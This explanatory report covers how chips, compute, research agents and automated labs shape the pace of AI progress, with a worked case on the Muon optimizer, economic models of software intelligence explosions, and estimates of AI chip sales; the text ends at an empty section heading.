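# How chips, power and automated laboratories affect the speed of AI progress

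## How AI research turns an idea into a result, and what it runs on

Modern AI systems are models, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers, or parameters, that a training procedure tunes on text, images and other data. Theory gives researchers only limited help in predicting which training procedure will work best, so they mostly find out by trying. In this research cycle, someone has an idea, tests it in an experiment, and uses the result to develop the next idea. The pace of AI progress depends on how quickly AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can complete the cycle, how many ideas they can test at once, and how much each successful idea contributes. These companies spend heavily on chips, data centres and electric power. They also do part of the research with AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as code and a computing cluster. Robotic laboratories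 extend this approach to physical experiments. Each of these investments affects a different part of the cycle.

### From an idea to a final training run

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists more than sixty tasks that make up AI research in _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) and groups them into six phases. Researchers decide what to work on, design the experiment, build the code and datasets, run the training and tests, analyse the results, and communicate the findings. The running phase includes watching the runs for trouble and keeping large clusters of machines working. OpenAI applies the same phases to its agents' work in *Research acceleration* (2026) and warns that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

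The training method Muon is a well-documented example. At each training step, the model processes a batch of data and the software computes a gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter to reduce the model's error. A rule called an optimizer turns gradients into changes to the parameters. For years most developers of large language models used an optimizer named AdamW. In 2024 Jordan and colleagues proposed Muon, which works on a whole matrix of parameters at a time. Muon keeps a decaying sum of recent gradients, M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ gives the strength of the update in each direction. It then replaces M with an approximation of UVᵀ, which has equal strength in every direction, so that a few directions do not dominate the learning.

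Muon had done well on small models, and the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI tested whether it worked on larger ones. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gains at first shrank as models grew. The team trained a model of 800 million parameters on 100 billion tokens (fragments of words). Plain Muon learned faster than AdamW early on, but some of the weights (another name for parameters) then grew too large. The team added weight decay, a technique from AdamW that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and this version finished ahead of both plain Muon and AdamW. Another problem was that the size of Muon's updates varied with the shape of the matrix. The team compared two corrections against a baseline, found that both lowered the error by the same amount, and kept the one that needed less computation.

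The team also had to write new code, because the usual way of dividing an optimizer's data among many chips handles each parameter separately, while Muon needs the whole matrix. The new version gathers the pieces of the matrix first. The team then ran larger tests on five models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters, first searching for the best AdamW settings so that poor tuning would not skew the comparison in Muon's favor. Muon matched AdamW's performance with about 52% of the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). Such a change raises algorithmic efficiency, which means that the same capability takes less training compute.

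That figure came from models far smaller than the ones companies release. Taken literally, the curves that Liu and colleagues fitted to their results imply that Muon's advantage narrows slowly as models grow. Other changes become more valuable with scale. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Small tests can therefore overstate or understate how much a change will help a large model, so researchers repeat them at increasing sizes before they commit to an expensive run.

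Moonshot next used Muon to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters. After 1.2 trillion tokens, it scored 37.2 on a programming test, against 29.3 for an equivalent model trained with AdamW. The two were almost level on a test of general knowledge, and the Muon model was slightly behind on one reasoning test. Moonshot continued training to 5.7 trillion tokens and released Moonlight, so Muon had now been used in a final training run, the run that produces the released model. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a new problem that arose at a larger size. In a model with 53 billion parameters, the internal scores that determine how strongly one token attends to another quickly rose above 1,000, a level that usually makes training unstable. The team added a mechanism that scales down the relevant weights whenever a score passes a threshold, and checked that it did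 no harm. With this addition, Moonshot used Muon for the final training run of Kimi K2, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in its error.

Because Moonshot published its results and code, other developers could build on them. The team behind the Portuguese-language models in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) ran one pilot on about 25 billion tokens, saw steadier gradients with Muon and AdamW combined than with AdamW alone, and used the combination for its full run. DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, chose Muon for its 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 model, citing faster learning and better stability. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that Muon's approximation will become too coarse for some layers of the largest models unless developers refine it.

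### Chips, clusters and the uses of compute

Most of this work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many multiplications in parallel. Nvidia's H100, a common unit of comparison, can carry out about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. Manufacturers typically use fast links to join eight GPUs into a node, as in the machines that trained Kimi K2. A slower network joins nodes into a cluster, and a data centre is the building that houses, powers and cools clusters.

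"Compute" means the amount of calculation available or used. Analysts count it in operations or in chip-hours, and converting between the two depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% utilisation for the main stage of training on H800 chips, or roughly 0.5 to 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour. Utilisation is usually lower in experiments than in final runs, because chips sit idle while jobs wait, fail or need debugging. An AI company can therefore get more research out of the same chips by reducing idle time.

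AI companies use compute mainly for experiments, final training runs and inference. Experiments test ideas and include the trials that prepare for a final run, which Epoch AI notes are often called "derisking runs". The final training run takes a minority of research and development spending at the companies that Denain and Wu examined. Inference is running trained models, whether to answer customers or to work as research agents. Companies also spend compute on generating artificial training data and on models that they never release. Much of the same hardware can serve all these purposes, so how much a new data centre speeds up research depends partly on which use gets the chips.

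### Finishing one run sooner, or running more at once

Extra chips can reduce latency, the time one job takes from start to finish, or raise throughput, the number of jobs that finish in a given period. Raising throughput is much easier. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a company with the equivalent of one million H100s could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. Moonshot's five test models could also have trained at the same time. But its weight-decay experiment made sense only after an earlier run had gone wrong, and adding chips doesn't remove the need to wait for such a result.

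A single run also contains work that must happen in order. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, identify two such chains. Each layer of a model needs the output of the layer before it, and each training step needs the parameters that the previous step produced. Developers can shorten the chain of steps by putting more data into each batch and spreading the batch over more chips, but the benefit runs out. A larger batch gives a more precise gradient, and beyond some point extra precision hardly helps. On one conjectured formula, a step with batch size b reduces the error by

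ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B/b),

where B is the critical batch size and ΔL_max is the gain from an infinitely large batch. At b = B a step achieves half the maximum gain. At ten times that size it achieves 91%, so ten times the data buys less than twice the progress. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume as their baseline that B grows with only the sixth root of training compute, which means that a run a hundred times larger can use batches only about 2.2 times larger. They also cite an estimate that implies considerably faster growth.

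Moving data is another obstacle. An H100 can perform about 299 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. As developers split a calculation across more chips, each piece eventually becomes so small that the chip spends its time waiting for data. The chips must also exchange partial results, and even a short message between nodes takes about a millionth of a second. Adding chips cannot remove that delay, though it is trivial today because a typical matrix multiplication in a large run takes a thousandth of a second or more.

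Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that in a three-month training run, utilisation starts to fall significantly above about 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times the largest run at the time, and that about 10³¹ operations is infeasible. Their theoretical model ignores several practical overheads, so the limits may be lower in practice. Much larger batches, or models with fewer, wider layers, would raise them.

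Small experiments run into the same limits at far lower chip counts. Moonshot's smallest test model used batches of 96 text sequences, enough to occupy 96 chips at one sequence per chip. Splitting the work further is possible but requires more communication between chips, so a company with a hundred thousand idle chips would do better to start other experiments than to use them all on this one.

### Four routes from infrastructure to faster progress

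More chips speed up AI research most directly by allowing more and quicker experiments. They shorten the queue, let a team test several variants at once, and make it practical to test at sizes where faults like Muon's show up. OpenAI describes compute as a gating factor for progress, one that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

Larger training runs can improve models even if the research cycle gets no shorter. Researchers often multiply training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency and call the product "effective compute". If a company halves the compute needed for a given capability and doubles the size of its training run, its effective compute quadruples. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, forecasts that the largest models of 2030 will need gigawatts of electric power and about 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of publication.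 Larger training runs and faster research compete for chips in the short run, though a better model may later speed up research by working as an agent.

AI agents let a company use inference compute to speed up research. They can write code, monitor runs and analyse results, which shortens the human part of the research cycle, and a company can run many copies at once. But the copies' experiments add to demand for the chips they share. Coordination may also limit progress. In a July 2026 report that Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises, Phil Trammell argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may depend on how well they can divide their work and combine the results.

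The longest route goes through the physical world. Better chips deliver more compute for the same money or power, and agents can help design them. In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses physical experiments, robots carry them out, and the results guide the next choice. Such laboratories could find materials for better hardware or produce measurements for training new models. These discoveries speed up AI research only after someone has turned them into a working product or a usable dataset, and new hardware must also be manufactured and installed.

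### How much a faster computer shortens the cycle

Suppose one research cycle takes six days, with three days for queueing and running on a cluster, three for human work on design, code and analysis, and no overlap between the two. Suppose also that doubling the compute halves the time on the cluster. This is an optimistic assumption, because there are limits to how far a single run can be spread across chips.

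| Compute | Cycle with human work unchanged | Cycle with human work halved |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 days | 4.5 days |
| Doubled | 4.5 days | 3 days |
| Unlimited | 3 days | 1.5 days |

Doubling the compute makes the cycle only about a third faster, since 6 divided by 4.5 is about 1.33. Unlimited compute would cut the cluster's part to nothing, but would make the whole cycle only twice as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that a job can't take less time than the parts of it that haven't been sped up.

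The value of each investment also depends on whether the other has already been made. After the first doubling of compute, human work takes up two thirds of the cycle. A second doubling would save only another three quarters of a day, while agents that halved the human work would save a day and a half.

The team could instead keep the six-day cycle and use the extra chips to test two ideas at once. This would double the results per cycle, provided that the team can prepare and analyse twice as many experiments in the same three days. Testing in parallel may be better if the ideas are independent, but the team needs the shorter cycle if the second idea depends on the result of the first. Agents that halve the human work may also start more experiments, which would lengthen the queue and extend the three days on the cluster to four or five. Economic models of research describe this interaction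 more generally, in terms of how far one input can make up for a shortage of another.

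## Economic models of research that needs computing power

Most economic models of AI research build on one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain long-run growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes its central equation as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, which in work on AI usually means algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, a team four times as large makes progress only twice as fast. The exponent β is positive, which means that ideas get harder to find as A rises, because researchers use up the easy gains first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated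 text from training data, which developers can do only once.

Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of technology, δL^λ/A^β. If the research team stays the same size, this rate falls as A rises, so an industry needs more and more effort to sustain steady growth.

Full automation would change this, because AI labour grows as the technology improves. A company that doubles the efficiency of its models can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If C is the fixed stock of chips, then research labour is L = CA and the growth rate becomes δC^λA^(λ−β). The ratio λ/β is the return to research. At a return of 2, doubling the total research effort eventually quadruples efficiency. At any return above 1, λ is greater than β, so the growth rate rises over time without extra hardware. Writers on AI call this a software intelligence explosion.

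Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from past data that the return could be high enough for such an explosion. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a chance of about 60% that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the same kind of equation and leaves out shortages of compute and data for simplicity.

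Setting L equal to CA also assumes that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli rejects this, since no number of first-year students could do the work of a leading AI researcher. Tadepalli's model instead splits research into tasks that can't substitute for one another. AI must become able to do more of these tasks and to do them with less compute, and an explosion requires a return above 1 on both. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both ranges extend below 1, and an explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. The model includes only the inference compute that runs the AI researchers and leaves out the chips they would need for experiments.

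### Adding experiment compute

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, replace L in the Jones equation with a research effort F that depends on both labour L and experiment compute K. In the simplest version,

F = L^(1−ε) K^ε.

The exponent ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one-percent change in one input. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the last dollar brings the same gain whichever input it buys, and each input's elasticity equals its share of spending. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for roughly two thirds of research spending, so they set ε at about 2/3. Doubling labour while compute stays fixed then multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. The return to research that matters for a software explosion falls to a third of what it was, and all of their estimates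 of this return are below 1.

In this version, enough labour can still make up for any shortage of compute. A more general formula, which economists call the constant-elasticity production function, allows for a hard limit:

Y = [aL^r + (1 − a)K^r]^(1/r).

Y is now the speed of progress, and Y, L and K all start at 1, their present level. The weight a is labour's initial importance. The parameter r describes how well one input can replace the other. At r = 1 they are perfect substitutes. As r approaches 0, the formula turns into the simpler one above. When r is negative, labour and compute are complements, so more of one largely can't make up for a lack of the other. Economists often convert r into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which is about 0.71 at r = −0.4.

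Suppose that compute stays at 1 and labour grows without limit. If r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero, leaving only the compute term, so Y approaches (1 − a)^(1/r). With a = 0.5 and r = −0.4, this limit is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, so even unlimited labour would make progress only about 5.7 times as fast as today. At r = −0.2, the limit is 32. The table gives the speed of progress for different amounts of labour, with compute fixed.

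| r | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 19.9 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 65.6 | 1,024 |
| Approaching 0 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 316 | No ceiling |

Ten times the labour gives nearly the same result in every row. An AI company could therefore measure the effect of a tenfold increase quite accurately and still not know whether its ceiling was 6 or 1,000. Progress would also slow after it neared the ceiling, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research effort could no longer grow.

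### How far away is the ceiling?

Epoch AI has used this formula to argue against a software explosion. It took r = −0.4 from a 2014 study of American manufacturing and concluded that acceleration would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought responds to this argument in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He writes that estimates from the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between roughly 2 and 100. He thinks that r in AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0.

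One argument is that the economic estimates come from situations quite unlike automated research. In a typical study, the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce has too few machines, but it can reorganise given time, and Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. The manufacturing studies also count workers without accounting for improvements in their ability. In a survey of only eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

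Davidson also considers which ceilings are plausible. With unlimited superintelligent labour, a company could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failures early and optimise all its software. Davidson therefore finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30, which rules out most of the economic estimates. This argument depends on an intuition about the quantity in dispute, so it will persuade only readers who share that intuition. A further argument is that developers can choose among several ways of improving AI, such as better tools around existing models or new sources of data, and would favour whichever needed the least compute.

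The most important disagreement is over what K stands for. Researchers need compute to run experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. When efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs to the formula then double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of r, and the ceiling no longer applies.

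A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are close to the size of the largest training runs. If such an experiment takes 1% of a company's compute, the company can run only 100 at a time, however efficient its algorithms become. Moonshot's work on Muon gives this reply some support, since the runaway attention scores appeared only in a model much larger than those it first tested. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that labour and compute are strong substitutes, but become strong complements once their model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments.

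Davidson gives two answers. The first is that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of the company's compute. The second is that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments. The historical argument is suggestive, but the worldwide count may be a poor guide to the few companies that run the largest models. If those companies took a growing share of the world's chips, the number of large experiments they could run may have fallen much less.

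A commenter on the forum version of Davidson's note objects that the formula treats labour and compute alike, so it also limits what extra compute can do. A company with modern researchers but only an abacus could set its own L and K to 1 and calculate that chips capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second would speed up its research only a few times. A company with one slow researcher could reach the same conclusion about adding billions of superintelligent ones. The commenter adds that compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, against perhaps three or four for labour. If the two were poor substitutes, companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper. At r = −0.4, a tenfold fall in the price of compute should roughly halve spending on compute relative to wages. The commenter thinks this prediction is plainly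 false.

The abacus example is a weaker objection to the formula than it seems, because a weight of 0.5 describes a company for which 1% more labour and 1% more compute are equally useful. At the abacus company, another researcher would have almost nothing to compute with, so the weight on labour would be close to zero. The record of the past 13 years is a stronger objection, at least if K is the raw amount of compute. But K could instead be defined as the number of near-frontier experiments, which has grown by far less than eight orders of magnitude. The case for a low ceiling therefore depends heavily on whether research needs near-frontier experiments.

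Davidson estimates an overall 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Davidson also expects differences in r between −0.2 and 0 to matter little in the early stages, but the table shows a larger effect. With 1,000 times the labour, progress is three times as fast at r = 0 as at r = −0.2.

### The strength of a feedback loop

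In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this dispute by asking only how strongly each part of the process responds to the one before it, without choosing a formula for how labour and compute combine. Better algorithms make models more capable, and these models help to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of its elasticities. For example, if 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability speeds up the discovery of new algorithms by 0.6%, the loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

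Existing algorithms also affect the search for new ones directly. In the Jones model this elasticity is 1 − β, which is below 1 because ideas get harder to find. Let c be the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency and d the response of discovery to capability. Progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or compute if

(1 − β) + c × d > 1.

The total has to exceed 1 because the growth rate is new discoveries divided by the existing level of efficiency. If a 1% higher level brings less than 1% more discoveries, the growth rate falls. If it brings more than 1%, the growth rate rises, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

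An acceleration may also be temporary, because elasticities can fall as one input becomes scarce. Agents might be unable to do some of the work people now do, such as judging which ideas are promising. They might run short of compute for experiments or for their own inference. Even if they found better algorithms, a lack of data or training compute could keep those algorithms from producing more capable models.

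AI may also speed up only some of the algorithms that matter. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and agents can improve only one. Even if they reduced that process's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double, and then the feedback loop would stall. This is an example of Amdahl's law. Some algorithms are also close to a natural limit. For example, code that runs at half of a chip's peak speed can get at most twice as fast.

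Cunningham and colleagues also separate the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that make a model useful elsewhere. Agents may get much better at tasks with quick, clear tests, such as making a program run faster, without improving as much at work that is harder to check. Gains in algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate while the effect on the economy lagged behind.

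### Fifteen percent per point

To put numbers on the loop, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. They also assume that discovery depends on capability only through total research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute. The condition then becomes

(λ/β) × e × c > 1,

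where λ/β is the return to research, as before, and e is the response of research effort to capability. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI score, so that each additional point is the same proportional improvement. With this definition, e is roughly the fractional rise in research effort from one more ECI point.

The return to research, λ/β, can be estimated from past growth rates. If algorithmic efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the Jones equation implies that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. The return is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.

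Comparing ECI scores with training compute across models gives a value of about 6.5 for c. If better algorithms raise capability just as extra training compute does, tripling algorithmic efficiency would add 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 ECI points. With a return of 1, those 7 points would have to triple research effort for the loop to sustain itself, which is an increase of 1/6.5, or about 15%, per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

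No one has measured this effect directly. For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Early in that period, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

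The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and it refers to people's own work, which is only one input to research. If labour has the one-third weight that Ho and Whitfill estimate, quadrupling its productivity would multiply research effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is 3% per point. However, e may recently have risen above its average. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be growing because recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did.

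The threshold is just as uncertain. The assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year comes from a 2024 estimate for the main stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of ten times a year for the whole development process. Using that estimate, with everything else unchanged, would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, below the 9% estimate. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, since OpenAI says that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would push the threshold back up. The comparison of 9% with 15% is therefore weak evidence that the loop falls short. Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note from the AI evaluation organisation METR.

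Another doubtful assumption is that a better algorithm helps equally at any scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that past improvements helped large training runs more than small ones. In their extreme example, capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Once A is greater than T, better algorithms don't raise capability until the company gets more compute. But researchers may have found so many methods suited to large runs because their compute was growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have reason to look for methods that improve small runs, and might find them.

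### How fast each loop can turn

Gains from chips and from revenue can add to those from software. The generation time of a feedback loop, Ord's term for how long one turn takes, matters as much as the gain from each turn. Over three years, a loop that improves its output by 30% every three months will multiply it by about 23, while a loop that takes three years per turn and doubles its output each time will only double it.

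The software loop can run fastest because developers can change the tools around a model or adjust an existing model without training a new one from scratch. A new generation of models takes longer, as the final training run alone can last for months. Adding AI researchers may not shorten these cycles much, because some steps must happen in order and the work is hard to coordinate. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, models growth when the technology for dividing and coordinating work limits how much research effort is useful at once. The limit makes no difference if this technology improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows. If it improves more slowly, an explosion takes longer to arrive, or progress settles at a faster but steady rate.

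A loop through chip technology takes longer because it includes every step between a design and a working data centre. Agents might design a better chip for existing factories, or help develop a new manufacturing process, which also requires new equipment. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an idealised version in 1985. Suppose AI researchers do all the work of doubling chip speeds, and the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the total never exceeds four years, however many doublings follow. Ord points out that this result depends on the time for each turn of the loop shrinking towards zero. If a turn can never take less than some minimum time, however short, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite at any date. Such a minimum is very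 likely because chips have to be physically manufactured.

Making more chips of an existing design avoids the wait for new technology, but once existing factories are full, output can grow only as fast as manufacturers can add equipment and buildings. The new chips also need data centres and electric power. This loop can still raise total compute a great deal, because each cycle may add a lot of capacity.

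A company that sells access to a more capable model can spend the income on compute to help train the next one. It doesn't have to wait for the income if investors will pay in advance, and Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment covers much of what AI companies spend. One growing company can also buy a larger share of the available chips, which may take little time. The industry as a whole can't do this, so once chips run short, reinvested revenue can increase its total compute only as fast as manufacturers produce more chips.

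Slow loops can still determine whether progress accelerates or stays steady, because Cunningham and colleagues' full condition adds up the strengths of the loops. At 9% per ECI point, the software loop has a strength of 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, so the economic loops would have to supply the remaining 0.4. Much of the acceleration would then come only after new compute arrived. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a combination, with full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors. Growth in the model becomes infinite within six years, though by Ord's argument a minimum generation time would prevent that final stage.

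## Sales and spending records: how much computing power exists and how much goes to experiments

In the economic models, the speed of research depends partly on K, the compute available for experiments. AI companies rarely publish that figure, so analysts have to estimate it from financial records. Chip sellers' accounts give a rough total for the world's compute, and investor documents from a few AI companies give some idea of how those companies divide their share between experiments and other uses.

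### New capacity and the total stock

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, doubling in less than five months, as buyers rushed to get Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence for this is not statistically significant. The market may also have been in a lull between two generations of chips. Nvidia has started shipping its new Rubin chips but had recorded no sales of them by the end of its July quarter.

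Epoch AI earlier estimated that sales grew 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1, by fitting a single exponential curve to all quarterly sales from 2022 to late 2025. That curve averages the 2023 surge with the slower growth that followed. In a three-year forecast, 3.3-fold annual growth multiplies sales by 36, while 2.5-fold growth multiplies them by 16.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that chipmakers had sold more than 15 million H100-equivalents in total by January 2026. This unit rates each type of chip by its peak speed relative to an H100, so a B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5 H100s and the older A100 as about a third of one. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Jason Li estimates that the total stock, measured in the same unit, grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. At that rate, chips less than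 a year old make up more than 60% of the world's AI compute.

### How analysts count the chips

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but rarely the number of chips sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how Epoch estimates chip sales from revenue. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from its compute products. Epoch's analysts subtract a few percent for software and cloud services, split the rest among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divide each model's share by its estimated price.

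Prices are the least certain part of the estimate because large buyers negotiate them privately. The analysts attribute about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, the chip generation that includes the H100 and H200. That would be about 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. The model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, which is 15% too low for Blackwell but only about 2% too low for the two together. The Hopper figure is not a fully independent test, though. Epoch AI's *Changelog* explains that a programming error had made some of the Nvidia prices too high. Correcting it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so the analysts raised their price assumptions slightly, which brought the count almost back to its earlier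 value.

Google's chips, called TPUs, require more guesswork. Google designs them and buys them from Broadcom, which handles the detailed design and orders them from the manufacturer. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking equipment in 2025. It says roughly 65% of such revenue comes from custom processors, and analysts think Google accounts for most of that, or around $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the cost of the parts. If the profit margin is 60% of the price, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. For the TPU v7, this method gives a price of about $12,000, with a range of $9,800 to $14,700. One research firm estimated $8,000, and at that price the same money would buy 50% more chips.

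Epoch AI's sales estimates are much more uncertain for some chips than for others. For the third quarter of 2025, it estimates that Nvidia sold 541,000 B300 chips, with a 90% range of 461,000 to 638,000. For the TPU v7, which was just entering production, the estimate is 51,000, with a range of 24,000 to 78,000.

The error was larger for Amazon's Trainium2 chips. In January 2026 the same dataset put total shipments at 2.5 million, with a note expressing relative confidence that they exceeded 2 million. A month later Amazon announced that 1.4 million were in place. The difference is about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 5% of the world's stock. That hardly affects the global total, but it would badly distort an estimate of the compute available to Anthropic, the main user of those chips.

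Growth rates are more reliable than totals. If an analyst underestimates prices by 10% in every quarter, every chip count is too high by the same proportion and the growth rate is still correct. The growth rate is wrong only if the error changes over time, for example when a new chip replaces one whose price was better known. The counts are based on sales, so they may include chips that can't be used until a data centre is finished.

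### More chips, faster chips and better use of each chip

Total compute can grow because buyers get more chips or because each chip is faster. The quarterly estimates give both the number of chips and their combined speed, so readers can separate the two effects.

| Chips and period | Number of chips | Peak speed per chip | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, first quarter of 2023 to first quarter of 2024 | × 4.5 | × 1.4 | × 6.2 |
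| Nvidia, third quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | × 0.97 | × 2.9 | × 2.9 |
| Google TPU, third quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | × 1.4 | × 3.1 | × 4.4 |
| Google TPU, second to third quarter of 2026 | × 1.65 | × 1.2 | × 2.0 |

In 2023 Nvidia's growth came mainly from selling more chips. Between 2024 and 2025 its quarterly sales fell slightly, from about 1.07 million chips to 1.03 million, but the move from Hopper to Blackwell nearly tripled the combined speed of the chips sold. Part of that gain came from the H20 dropping out of sales. The H20 was a much slower chip that Nvidia made for China and that the US government eventually banned from export. Excluding the H20, the number of chips rose by 28% and the speed per chip by a factor of 2.3.

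The last row covers only the third quarter of 2026. Venkat Somala and Josh You of Epoch AI estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs that quarter, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. That is up to an eighth of all the AI compute that existed in January. Most of the quarter's growth came from extra chips, and a smaller part came from a shift to more powerful models.

Over a longer period, increases in the number of chips and in the speed of each chip have been about equally important, at least in the largest machines. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a 2025 study by Pilz and colleagues in which the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year.

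Extra chips mainly let a company run more experiments at once. A faster chip can also shorten the steps that must happen in order within a single run, provided that its memory and network connections are fast enough. Speed per chip improves in jumps, when a new generation arrives, so a few quarters of slow growth may be weak evidence about the longer trend.

Sales records don't show how fully companies use their chips. A company that raises its utilisation from 20% to 30% gets as much extra computation as it would from buying 50% more chips. Utilisation may fall as training methods change. Denain and Wu assume a lower rate for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, because the chips spend much of their time generating the attempts.

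Companies publish little that would separate efficiency gains from other changes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic reports that its Opus 5.5 model costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. The company attributes this to both lower prices and improved efficiency, so the efficiency gain alone could be much smaller.

### Capacity to run agents

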